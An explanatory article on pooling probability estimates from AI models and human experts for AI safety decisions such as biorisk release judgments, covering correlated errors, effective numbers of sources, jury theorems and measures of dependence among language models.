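# Combining AI and human probability estimates on AI safety questions when their errors are correlated

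## What is being combined, and what does it mean for estimates to be independent?

Opinion pooling, or forecast aggregation, combines several probability estimates for the same event into one. Statisticians and philosophers have worked on it for decades, mostly for panels of human experts. AI developers now face the same problem with panels that include both humans and language models.

Suppose a developer wants to know, before releasing a new model, how likely the model is to give a novice real help in producing a pathogen. The developer asks three AI models from different companies and two biosecurity experts, and needs a single figure for the release decision. If all three AI models answer 50%, whether their answers together are stronger evidence than one alone depends on how each model arrived at its answer.

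The five sources must also be answering the same question, so "real help" needs a criterion that somebody could check. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe one such check in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* In 2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had several AI models. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the group with AI access and 6.6% of the group without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI access were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without. An expert thinking of laboratory work and an expert thinking of computer-based problems could therefore give very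 different probabilities and both be right, but the average of their answers would not be a meaningful estimate for either question.

### What each kind of source supplies

An AI forecaster turns a question into a probability. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models the title and background of 568 questions with known answers and asked each model for one number between 0 and 1 for each question. A developer can collect hundreds of such estimates in an afternoon.

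An AI grader has the narrower job of judging whether an output or event meets a stated criterion, for example whether a protocol written by the new model names the right DNA fragments. It usually gives a verdict rather than a probability, and the developer needs some idea of how often the grader is wrong before using that verdict to help answer the release question.

Domain experts bring knowledge that may never have been written down, such as how cell cultures tend to fail when inexperienced people handle them. They can also answer conditional questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models had reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists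 on a troubleshooting test.

Trained forecasters may know little virology, but they have practice putting numbers on uncertain events. The best known are "superforecasters", people with a track record of accurate predictions. Parry and colleagues asked 30 of them, along with 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, to predict the Active Site result. The superforecasters came closest, but the ranking is tentative because the groups were small.

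Estimates from crowds and markets already combine many people's judgments. Metaculus, the forecasting platform from which Spiro took the questions, publishes a median of its members' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. A prediction market produces a price at which people trade on the event. A developer who adds a crowd's figure to the panel therefore also adds any dependence among the crowd members' forecasts.

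### Probabilities, odds and scores

A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that the event happens for every nine that it does not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −2.2. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Log-odds are useful because a piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, and so adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability.

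Two measures describe how good a source is. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 10% for an event that then happens scores 0.81, which is very bad, since lower is better and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On Spiro's questions the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 and the best of the three models 0.161. (The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long since superseded.)

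A source is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events to which it gives a 10% probability happens. A calibrated source can still be uninformative. If one in ten new models is dangerous, a source that gives every new model a 10% chance of being dangerous is calibrated, but its estimates don't help distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

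The word "error" has two meanings in this field. Spiro uses it to mean the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 30% for an event that happens has an error of −0.7. But 30% may have been the best estimate anyone could have made, in which case the gap is due to chance rather than poor judgment. Some researchers therefore measure error against the best attainable probability, where that can be known.

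### Independence given the truth

Two good sources will usually agree, so agreement alone is no cause for suspicion. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and that a source raises an alarm about 90 of the dangerous models and, wrongly, about 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It raises 180 alarms in all, so the chance of an alarm about a randomly chosen model is 18%. Suppose also that a second source works separately and is exactly as good. Once the first has raised an alarm about a model, the chance that the second does too rises from 18% to 50%. Their alarms are correlated only because both sources respond to the danger.

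Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, make the same argument about jurors. A competent juror's vote of "guilty" makes it likelier that the defendant is guilty, and hence likelier that another competent juror votes the same way. Unconditional independence is therefore the wrong thing to ask for. What matters is independence conditional on the truth: once we know whether the defendant is guilty, one juror's vote should tell us nothing more about another's. For two sources A and B the condition reads

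P(A and B raise an alarm | truth) = P(A raises an alarm | truth) × P(B raises an alarm | truth),

and it has to hold for the dangerous models and the harmless ones separately. In the imaginary set it does. Among harmless models each source raises a false alarm one time in ten, and it does so one time in ten even when the other source has already gone wrong. If instead both raised false alarms about the same 90 harmless models, the agreement would look just as impressive and would be worth much less.

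The condition can fail even if the sources never communicate. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine jurors who see more good in a defendant on sunny days. Whether the defendant is innocent or guilty, one juror's lenient verdict makes another's more likely, because the same weather affects both. A shared prompt can affect AI models in the same way. If the developer sends all three the same alarming background paragraph, it may raise all three estimates whether or not the new model is dangerous.

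People are bad at accounting for dependence between estimates. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* reports on a study in which participants who saw only consultants' areas of expertise preferred a diverse group, while those who saw only the consultants' predictions put more trust in consultants who gave similar answers.

### Three answers of 50%

The example of the developer's three AI models shows how much the distinction matters. The models share a starting point, or prior, of 10% before they examine the question, and each then answers 50%.

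Suppose first that each has found separate evidence, independent given the truth. Moving from 10% to 50% means moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 1, so each source's evidence multiplies the odds by 9. The evidence of all three together gives

1/9 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81,

or odds of 81 to 1, which is a probability of 98.8%. The result looks extravagant, since nobody on the panel went above 50%, but a count bears it out. The sources in the imaginary set of 1,000 models are exactly of this kind: half of each one's 180 alarms are correct. Three of them working separately would all raise the alarm about 72.9 of the 100 dangerous models on average (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and about only 0.9 of the 900 harmless ones. Of the models that set off all three alarms, 98.8% are dangerous.

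Now suppose all three AI models read the same report, and it moved each of them from 10% to 50%. The report is one piece of evidence, so we multiply the odds by 9 only once and get 50%. In the count, all three alarms sound for the same 180 models, of which 90 are dangerous.

So when all three sources answer 50%, the probability could be 50% or 98.8%. Checking each source's record separately would not show which, because every source in the example is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Most real panels fall somewhere between the two cases, depending on how much of their evidence overlaps.

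The calculation for separate evidence comes from *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich, 2010), which derives it for any number of people with a common prior. An earlier version, *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004), has the plainest explanation of why it works. Each person's estimate already includes the prior, so multiplying three estimates counts the prior three times. The formula then divides by the prior twice, so it counts only once.

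The same three answers can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the prior. If the prior is 90% instead of 10%, an answer of 50% means that each source has found evidence against the danger, and three independent pieces of evidence like this would lower the probability to about 1.2%. A developer who collects only the answers can't do this calculation, because it also requires knowing what the sources believed beforehand.

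In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) consider the principle that if everyone on a panel gives the same probability, the panel should adopt it. They find this principle compelling when all members hold the same information, as they might after a long discussion, but it fails when members hold different private information. For example, if climate experts have each moved from a much lower prior to 90% because of their own separate evidence, the panel's probability should be higher than 90%.

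### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

Agreement that is too close can conceal two different faults, one in how the developer counts and the other in the estimates themselves.

Sources can share evidence without any of them being flawed. A sound report moved all three AI models to 50%, which was the right response to it. The developer makes an error only by treating their answers as three separate findings and arriving at 98.8%, and can avoid it by counting the report once.

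A plain average avoids that fault, since the average of three answers of 50% is 50%. But it ignores who knows what, so it goes wrong when one person knows something the others do not. Suppose that four members of a panel have learned nothing and answer with the prior of 10%, while a virologist with sound private evidence answers 50%. The panel's answer should be 50%, because the other four have no evidence to set against the virologist's, but the average is 18%. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains why adjusting the weights cannot fully fix this. A forecaster's weight applies equally to their shared and private information, so a weighted average has to give too much weight to the shared part or too little to the private part.

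A shared mistake is a bias that makes the sources err in the same direction, and counting the sources correctly does not remove it. The forecasts of the Active Site trial seem to be an example. Parry and colleagues report that superforecasters gave a median forecast of 16% for the share of novices who would finish the core tasks with AI help. The median was 40% among virologists, and biosecurity experts fell in between. The actual share was 5.2%, but no weighted average of the three medians could have been below 16%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation for the gap. The group with AI access had 77 members, and if the true success rate had been 16%, a result this low would occur in fewer than one trial in a hundred. However, this was one trial with one set of AI models, so it cannot show that the same people would overestimate the result of the next one.

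In their study of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues separate three ways in which combining forecasts can improve them: it can reduce bias, reduce noise (random scatter) or extract more valid information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods did all three to some degree. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) notes that adding forecasters does not reduce the bias that comes from shared information.

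The two faults can also occur together, when the evidence that everyone rightly relies on is itself misleading. In the Active Site trial, for example, one task was to assemble plasmids, small rings of DNA, from a bank of fragments. According to the original coding, 56 participants with AI access requested the correct fragments, but only 12 of them (21%) made the correct plasmids. A careful reader would conclude that the obstacle was manual skill, which a chatbot can do little to improve. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans rechecked the laboratory notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 participants had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%. Part of the failure was due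 to bad advice from the AI models of mid-2025, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

Anyone who forecast the danger of a newer model from the original coding would have been led to underestimate it. Ten such forecasters, human or AI, would all have erred in the same direction, even if none of them reasoned badly. Dietrich and Spiekermann's diagrams include this case, where the truth affects the evidence and the opinions depend only on the evidence. Adding forecasters can correct individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but the panel can be right no more often than the evidence supports the correct answer.

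### How sources come to depend on one another

Five routes matter most for a panel like the developer's.

- **Common training data.** All the major language models learn from large parts of the public internet, and Spiro suggests that they pick up the same narratives and base rates there.
- **Similar post-training.** Developers tune their models on people's ratings of answers, which may teach models from different companies similar habits in stating how likely things are.
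- **The same search results.** Models that look a question up before answering may find the same few articles, and then one reporter's slip reaches them all.
- **Experts who read one another.** Giberson, in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, summarises a 2011 experiment in which seeing other people's estimates narrowed the spread of answers without making the average more accurate.
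- **Experts who consult the models.** *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) examined people who forecast with a language model as their assistant, an arrangement that can improve their accuracy and can also carry the model's errors into a human estimate.

Using models from different companies only partly closes the first two routes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. Spiro's three models shared many of their errors even though they came from three different companies.

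Contact between experts is harder to judge, because it spreads knowledge as well as mistakes. Parry and colleagues showed their 77 original respondents the trial results and the other respondents' forecasts, then asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. The 65 who replied gave estimates that were much closer together than before. Some of that convergence must be a proper response to new evidence and some may be imitation, but we can't tell how much of each because respondents received the results and the forecasts together. Contact also doesn't always produce agreement. In the forecasting tournament behind *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, participants could discuss their forecasts and try to persuade each other, but the biorisk experts' final probability of a pathogen killing more than 1% of the population was still over twice the superforecasters'.

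Spiro looked for signs that consulting AI models had influenced human forecasters, comparing Metaculus forecasts made before and after ChatGPT appeared, and detected none, though the test had little power to find a small effect. A developer can ask experts whether they used a model and which one, and can check a search log to see which articles an AI forecaster retrieved. It is much harder to trace what two models absorbed in training, so the developer has to infer that dependence from their errors.

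## How much does correlation cost, and how is it measured?

To infer dependence from errors, a developer needs past questions with known answers. The usual measure of dependence is the error correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A short calculation shows how much a given correlation reduces the benefit of a larger panel.

### What an average gains from more sources

Suppose n sources are equally accurate. Each source's error averages zero over many questions and has variance s² (the mean squared error), and the errors of any two sources have correlation r. The developer takes the plain average of the estimates, so the error of the combined estimate is the average of the n errors.

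Squaring that sum produces n² products. In n of them a source's error multiplies itself, which contributes s² on average. In the other n(n − 1), the errors of two different sources multiply each other, which contributes rs². Adding these up and dividing by n² gives

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Only the second term in the last bracket shrinks as the panel grows. If a typical error is 20 percentage points and r is 0.4, averaging nine sources reduces it to 13.7 points, and averaging a million reduces it only to 12.6. Averaging nine independent sources would reduce it to 6.7.

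An average of m independent sources has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/r. With nine sources, a correlation of 0.1 gives an effective number of 5.0 (ceiling 10), 0.4 gives 2.1 (ceiling 2.5), and 0.77 gives 1.3 (ceiling 1.3). All three correlations are realistic. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds and measured an average of 0.77 among three AI forecasters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine AI graders.

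*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that when sources' errors follow a joint normal distribution, a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (Jacobs, 1995) reached a similar conclusion for experts who give probabilities. It gives the exact equivalent number of independent experts in some cases and only upper and lower bounds in others.

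The formula applies to a plain average of equally good, equally correlated sources, and unequal weights can sometimes do better. It leaves out any error that is the same on every question, because correlation measures only how errors vary together around their averages. If nine sources are each 10 points too high on average, their errors can be uncorrelated while their combined estimate is still 10 points too high on average. A developer therefore needs each source's mean error as well as the correlations.

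It is also easy to confuse the correlation between experts' errors, which the formula needs, with the correlation between their estimates. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) describes 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who forecast advertising sales from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, and in studies of sports forecasting the figures ranged from 0.84 to 0.97. These are all correlations between estimates. Good sources tend to agree even when their errors are unrelated, so using these figures as error correlations would overstate how redundant the experts are.

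### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

Graders often return verdicts rather than probabilities, and the developer may then go with the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic jury theorem about majorities in 1785, and the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the probability of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, if each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%.

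Now suppose the nine voters all rely on the same evidence. On five questions out of six the evidence is sound, and each voter is right 80% of the time. On the sixth it is misleading, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right on 70% of all questions, but the majority of nine is now right on only 82%. Adding voters cannot raise this above 83%, the share of questions on which the evidence is sound.

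Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. They note that even an arbitrarily large jury may therefore be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Similarly, if the test results that every grader reads are misleading one time in ten, no number of graders can give a developer 95% confidence that a model is safe.

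*Jury Theorems* explains why the theorem usually still doesn't apply when votes are treated as independent given the shared evidence. The theorem assumes that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong in every case. Fixing the evidence makes independence plausible, but it also separates out the cases where the evidence misleads, and in those cases each voter is more likely to be wrong. The two assumptions are therefore rarely plausible together.

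The correlation between each pair of voters does not determine how often the majority is right, even when the voters are equally accurate. For example, suppose three graders are each wrong on 30 of 100 outputs, and every pair is wrong together on 15. The correlation between any two graders' errors is then 0.29. If every pair shares the same 15 errors, the majority is wrong only on those outputs and right on the other 85. If each pair shares a separate 15, the majority is wrong on 45 outputs and right on only 55, while each grader alone is right on 70.

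It therefore helps to test the majority directly. Kohli estimated how often each grader made each kind of error on easy, medium and hard items, then simulated graders with the same error rates who voted independently. The gap between the simulated majority's accuracy and the real majority's measures how much accuracy is lost because the graders' errors are dependent, beyond what item difficulty explains.

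### The spread of the forecasts

When probability forecasts are averaged, the squared error of the average exactly equals the mean squared error of the individual forecasts minus their spread, which is their mean squared distance from the average. Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1994, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI forecasters.

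Suppose one source answers 20% and another 60%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.16, with a mean of 0.40. The average forecast is 40%, with a squared error of 0.36. The difference of 0.04 equals the spread, since each source is 0.2 from the average and 0.2 squared is 0.04. If the event doesn't happen, the mean squared error is 0.20 and the average forecast's squared error is 0.16, so the difference is again 0.04.

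More spread in a panel improves its average only when the members' mean squared error rises by less than the spread does. If the two sources had both answered 40% instead of 20% and 60%, the average would still be 40%, with the same squared error. The spread would be 0.04 lower, but so would the members' mean squared error.

Experts can also disagree because their estimates are unreliable. Broomell and Budescu model each expert's estimate as a weighted sum of pieces of information plus random noise. In their model, if two experts use the same information in the same way, but their noise has the same variance as their signal, their estimates have a correlation of only 0.5, so they look fairly independent. Averaging many such experts would remove the noise but could not add any information that the first one lacked. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) also distinguishes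 information from noise, and argues that differences in information often matter more when people's probabilities are combined.

Aitchison and colleagues found a case where including a model with different forecasts did improve accuracy. They tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five AI models on 113 questions. Removing Grok 4 from the best team reduced accuracy more than removing any other member, although Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy on its own. Its forecasts were nearly as good as those of the other leading models but differed more from them. With so few questions, the size of the gain is uncertain.

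### Six measures of dependence

Researchers use different measures for probabilities, verdicts and multiple-choice answers, and their values are not interchangeable.

| Measure | Suited to | What goes into it | Value for unrelated sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of signed errors | Probabilities | Forecast minus outcome on each question | 0, if outcomes contain no chance |
| Phi coefficient | Right-or-wrong verdicts | How often both sources err, compared with the product of their error rates | 0 |
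| Agreement when both err | Multiple-choice answers | How often two wrong answers are the same | 1/3 with four options, if the wrong ones are equally tempting |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Probabilities | The two forecasts, without the outcome | No fixed value |
| Chance-adjusted agreement (CAPA) | Multiple-choice answers with probabilities | Agreement beyond what the sources' accuracy would produce | 0 |
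| Eigenvalue effective number | A whole panel | The correlations between all pairs | The number of sources |

The first measure takes into account the sign of each error, which affects whether errors cancel when the estimates are averaged. If one source is 20 points too high on a question and another is 20 points too low, their average is exactly right, but if both are 20 points too high, the average is too. A correlation between squared errors would not distinguish these cases, because squaring removes the sign and leaves only the size of each error.

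The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation applied to errors coded as 1 for wrong and 0 for right. Suppose two graders are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 outputs. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 10. If they are both wrong on 50, phi is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44. Phi is harder to interpret when the graders differ in accuracy. If one grader errs on 5% of outputs and the other on 20%, phi cannot exceed 0.46, even if the weaker grader repeats all of the better grader's mistakes.

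Phi also does not take into account which wrong answer a source gave. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On one set of four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random choice. However, one third is too low a baseline when some wrong options are more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracts 80% of all wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two independent test-takers will agree on 66% of their joint errors. This agreement would still harm a majority vote, but it would not show that the models had learned from the same texts. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

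Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Aitchison and colleagues use, measures how far each of two forecasts lies from their midpoint, on a scale based on information rather than percentage points. It gives more weight to differences near 0% or 100%, so the gap between 1% and 5% counts about nine times as much as the gap between 50% and 54%. This is convenient for comparing forecasts of rare disasters. The developer can calculate it before anyone knows the outcome, but because it doesn't take outcomes into account, the developer can't use it to tell whether two different forecasts reflect different knowledge or only different mistakes.

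CAPA comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It starts from the problem that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, while for two with 50% accuracy the figure is 50%. CAPA therefore has the form

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

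Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Different wrong answers thus count as disagreement, and a model that puts 51% on an option counts as close to one that puts 49% on it. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that put the same average probability on the right answer as the real models do and divide the rest evenly among the wrong ones. If there are four options and both models put an average of 60% on the right answer, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + (0.4 × 0.4)/3, or 0.41. If observed agreement is 0.55, CAPA is then 0.23.

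The eigenvalue version of the effective number summarises a whole panel. The developer arranges all the pairwise correlations in a square table and finds its largest eigenvalue, which measures the strongest pattern the errors share. The effective number is the number of sources divided by this eigenvalue. When all pairs are equally correlated, this gives the same result as the earlier formula, and for Kohli's nine graders the two results are nearly equal (2.16 and 2.18).

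The eigenvalue version and the earlier formula, which uses the average correlation, can give different results when some sources copy one another. Suppose that five of nine equally accurate sources are copies of one another and the other four are independent. The eigenvalue version values the panel at 1.8 independent sources. The earlier formula gives 2.8, which is correct for a plain average. A developer who spotted the copies could count them once and have five independent sources.

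### Chance that every source shares

Correlations of signed errors have a trap in them. Imagine two perfect forecasters of a fair coin who both answer 50% before every toss. When the coin lands heads, each has an error of −0.5, and when it lands tails, each has an error of +0.5. Their errors have a correlation of 1, although neither has made a mistake. (CAPA would be 0 here, which is no better as a guide to whether the forecasters are copies of each other.)

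To see how this affects real forecasts, split each error into two parts:

forecast − outcome = (forecast − best attainable probability) + (best attainable probability − outcome).

Each source's error combines its own mistake with chance, which is identical for every source on a given question. Suppose the chance part has a variance of 0.10, as it does for events whose best attainable probability is about 11%, and each source's own mistake has a variance of 0.03 (a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points) and is unrelated to anyone else's. The total variance for each source is then 0.13, of which 0.10 is shared, so the measured correlation is 0.10/0.13, or 0.77, even though the sources have no mistakes in common.

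With that correlation, nine sources have an effective number of only 1.3. But averaging them cuts the private error from 0.03 to 0.0033. The expected Brier score falls from 0.130 to 0.103, when a perfect forecaster would score 0.100, so averaging removes eight ninths of the avoidable error. The formula is correct for the total squared error, but most of that total is due to chance. A developer who dropped eight sources because of the 1.3 figure would lose nearly all the benefit.

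For another panel with the same measured correlation, pessimism about averaging could be justified. Suppose chance contributes 0.04, a mistake common to all sources contributes 0.06, and each source's private error contributes 0.03. The shared variance is again 0.10 out of 0.13. Averaging nine of these sources reduces the private error but not the common mistake, so the removable error falls only from 0.09 to 0.063.

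This makes some published correlations hard to interpret. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reports that the correlation between six models' squared errors was 0.42 on events before their training cutoffs and 0.62 on later ones. The paper suggests that the models all hedge toward base rates on unfamiliar events. If so, they will all score badly on the same surprising outcomes, even where the base rate was the best available forecast. Some of the increase could therefore come from chance in the outcomes, which affects all the models' scores together but matters less when the training data already includes the outcome.

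Graders face a similar problem when the answer key is wrong. Every grader who correctly judges a mislabelled output appears to err, which makes the graders' errors look correlated.

### Using a benchmark to separate chance from mistakes

The best attainable probability is usually unknown, but a strong forecast can serve as a benchmark in its place. The developer subtracts the benchmark, rather than the outcome, from each source's forecast and correlates the differences. With a perfect benchmark, the correlation in the panel without shared mistakes drops from 0.77 to 0, while the correlation in the panel with a shared mistake drops only to 0.67.

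Real benchmarks have errors, so subtracting the same benchmark from every source adds some correlation. If the benchmark's error has a variance of 0.01 and is unrelated to the sources' errors, the panel without shared mistakes will show a correlation of 0.25. That is too high, but much closer to the truth than 0.77. A benchmark that shares the sources' errors is more dangerous, because subtracting it hides those errors. For this reason, a crowd whose members consult the AI models under test would be a poor benchmark.

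A benchmark's overall score can help separate shared mistakes from chance, even without the individual forecasts. A rough calculation on Spiro's questions assumes that the Metaculus crowd (Brier score 0.084) is the best attainable forecast, that all three models score the same as the best one (0.161), and that there is no average bias. Chance alone would then produce a correlation of 0.084/0.161, or about 0.52. The measured correlation of 0.77 is well above that, so the models do seem to share mistakes. Each model would have 0.077 of removable error (0.161 minus 0.084), of which about 0.040 would be common to all three. The effective number of models would be about 1.5 for removable error, compared with 1.2 using the raw correlation.

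The crowd was surely not perfect, and if a better forecast was attainable, more of the correlation comes from shared mistakes and less from chance. The crowd may also have known things that the models did not, since the models saw only each question's title and background. The calculation counts this missing information as a shared mistake, although a search tool might let the models find it.

Developers can also reduce the part of forecast error that comes from chance by asking about rates instead of single events. For example, the answer to "what share of novices will finish the core tasks?" averages over many people. In the Active Site trial, chance would typically have moved the result by only about 2.5 percentage points, far less than the error in any group's median forecast. Errors on such questions come mostly from mistakes rather than chance, so their correlation across many trials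 would be a much better guide to the mistakes the sources share.

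## How far do AI forecasters share their errors, and why?

On test questions and numerical estimates, AI models from different companies often get the same questions wrong in the same way. This is clearer evidence of shared errors than forecasts provide, because the questions already have settled answers, so chance in the outcome cannot make models look as if they share mistakes. Forecasts also suggest that models share errors, even after a rough allowance for chance, but the causes are much less clear.

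### Questions with settled answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares more than 350 models on three tasks. In the first, 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a public leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. In the second, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run by Stanford. In the third, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of those résumé-job pairs by hand for comparison.

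The 60% agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from Helm. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. Some pairs agreed far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no announced connection between them. A developer who picks models from different companies could therefore still end up with two that make almost identical errors.

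The researchers also estimated how much each shared feature adds to agreement on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, a shared developer adds 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture adds 7.6. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, that adds about 5 points. On Helm, which lacked architecture data, a shared developer adds only 2.2 points, while the same difference in accuracy adds 13.5. By the Helm estimates, two leading models from different companies would share more errors than two average models from the same company.

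Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar errors. They compared 130 models using CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure, and paired only models from different developers. The questions may partly explain this trend. Weak models make many careless errors, which are scattered, while strong models err mainly where a wrong option is very tempting or the answer key is mistaken, so they tend to choose the same option. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, so difficulty alone does not explain the trend. But they defined difficulty by how many models got a question wrong, which does not show whether one wrong option was especially tempting.

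The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested 24 models and found that the strongest pattern, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one very small model, so it probably explains little of the agreement among strong models.

In the résumé task, the models' deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings, because the same human rating is subtracted from every model's rating.

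Numerical estimates avoid the problems with answer options. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 openly available models 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too large has an error of +1. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which let the researchers split every error into three parts:

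error = the model's overall bias + its typical deviation on that question + the variation of the single answer.

Averaging repeated answers from one model reduces only the error that varies between its answers to the same question. In the median model, the deviation those answers shared on each question made up 91% of the variance, so thirty answers were worth only 1.1 independent ones. Teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. When teams of five saw one another's answers and revised their own, the spread of answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question hardly changed.

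Different models shared less error than copies of one model, but single answers from two different models still had an error correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, even thirty equally accurate models would be equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation comes from a shared tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. After the researchers corrected for this tendency, the models' average errors on each question still had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, depending on the method. Mistakes in the answer key explain little of the shared error, since dropping the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged changed it by only about 5%.

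The models in this study are small (3 to 72 billion parameters), and the researchers switched off extended reasoning, so frontier models could behave differently. One exception was a set of 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, where teams of thirty reduced one model's error by 22%. Averaging helps more when a model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

### Forecasts of real events

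In Spiro's forecasting study, error correlations averaged 0.77 across three pairs of models. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

All three models also leaned toward "yes", with forecasts that were too high by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. The correlation doesn't measure this lean, and the average of the three models' forecasts would still be 11 points too high. The lean may come from hedging rather than a general tendency to expect events to happen. If most of the questions resolved "no", a model that hedged toward 50% whenever it was unsure would show the same lean.

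The models may also have seen some of the answers in training, because Spiro collected the forecasts in 2025 on questions that had resolved as early as 2019. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models gave the correct answer more than 95% probability. Without the 154 flagged questions (27%), the average correlation was 0.78, so leaks of this kind do not explain the result. The rule is crude, since it also flags easy questions and misses answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

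Chance in the outcomes matters more. The earlier estimate, that all three models shared about half of their removable error, assumed that the models were equally accurate and had no lean. Each model's figures allow a better calculation. Subtracting the squared lean from the Brier score gives an error variance of 0.183 − 0.118² = 0.169 for GPT-4o and 0.156 for Claude. Their errors have a correlation of 0.822, so the covariance is 0.822 × √(0.169 × 0.156) = 0.133.

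Now suppose that the Metaculus crowd's forecasts were the best attainable. Chance then contributes the crowd's Brier score, 0.084, to both variances and to the covariance. Subtracting it leaves variances of 0.085 and 0.072 and a covariance of 0.049, so the correlation between the two models' own mistakes is

0.049 / √(0.085 × 0.072) = 0.63.

The same steps give 0.49 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.45 for Claude and Gemini, which brings the average to 0.52. On the 414 questions that Spiro did not flag, the crowd scored 0.100 and the models scored between 0.212 and 0.248. The same average for those questions is about 0.6.

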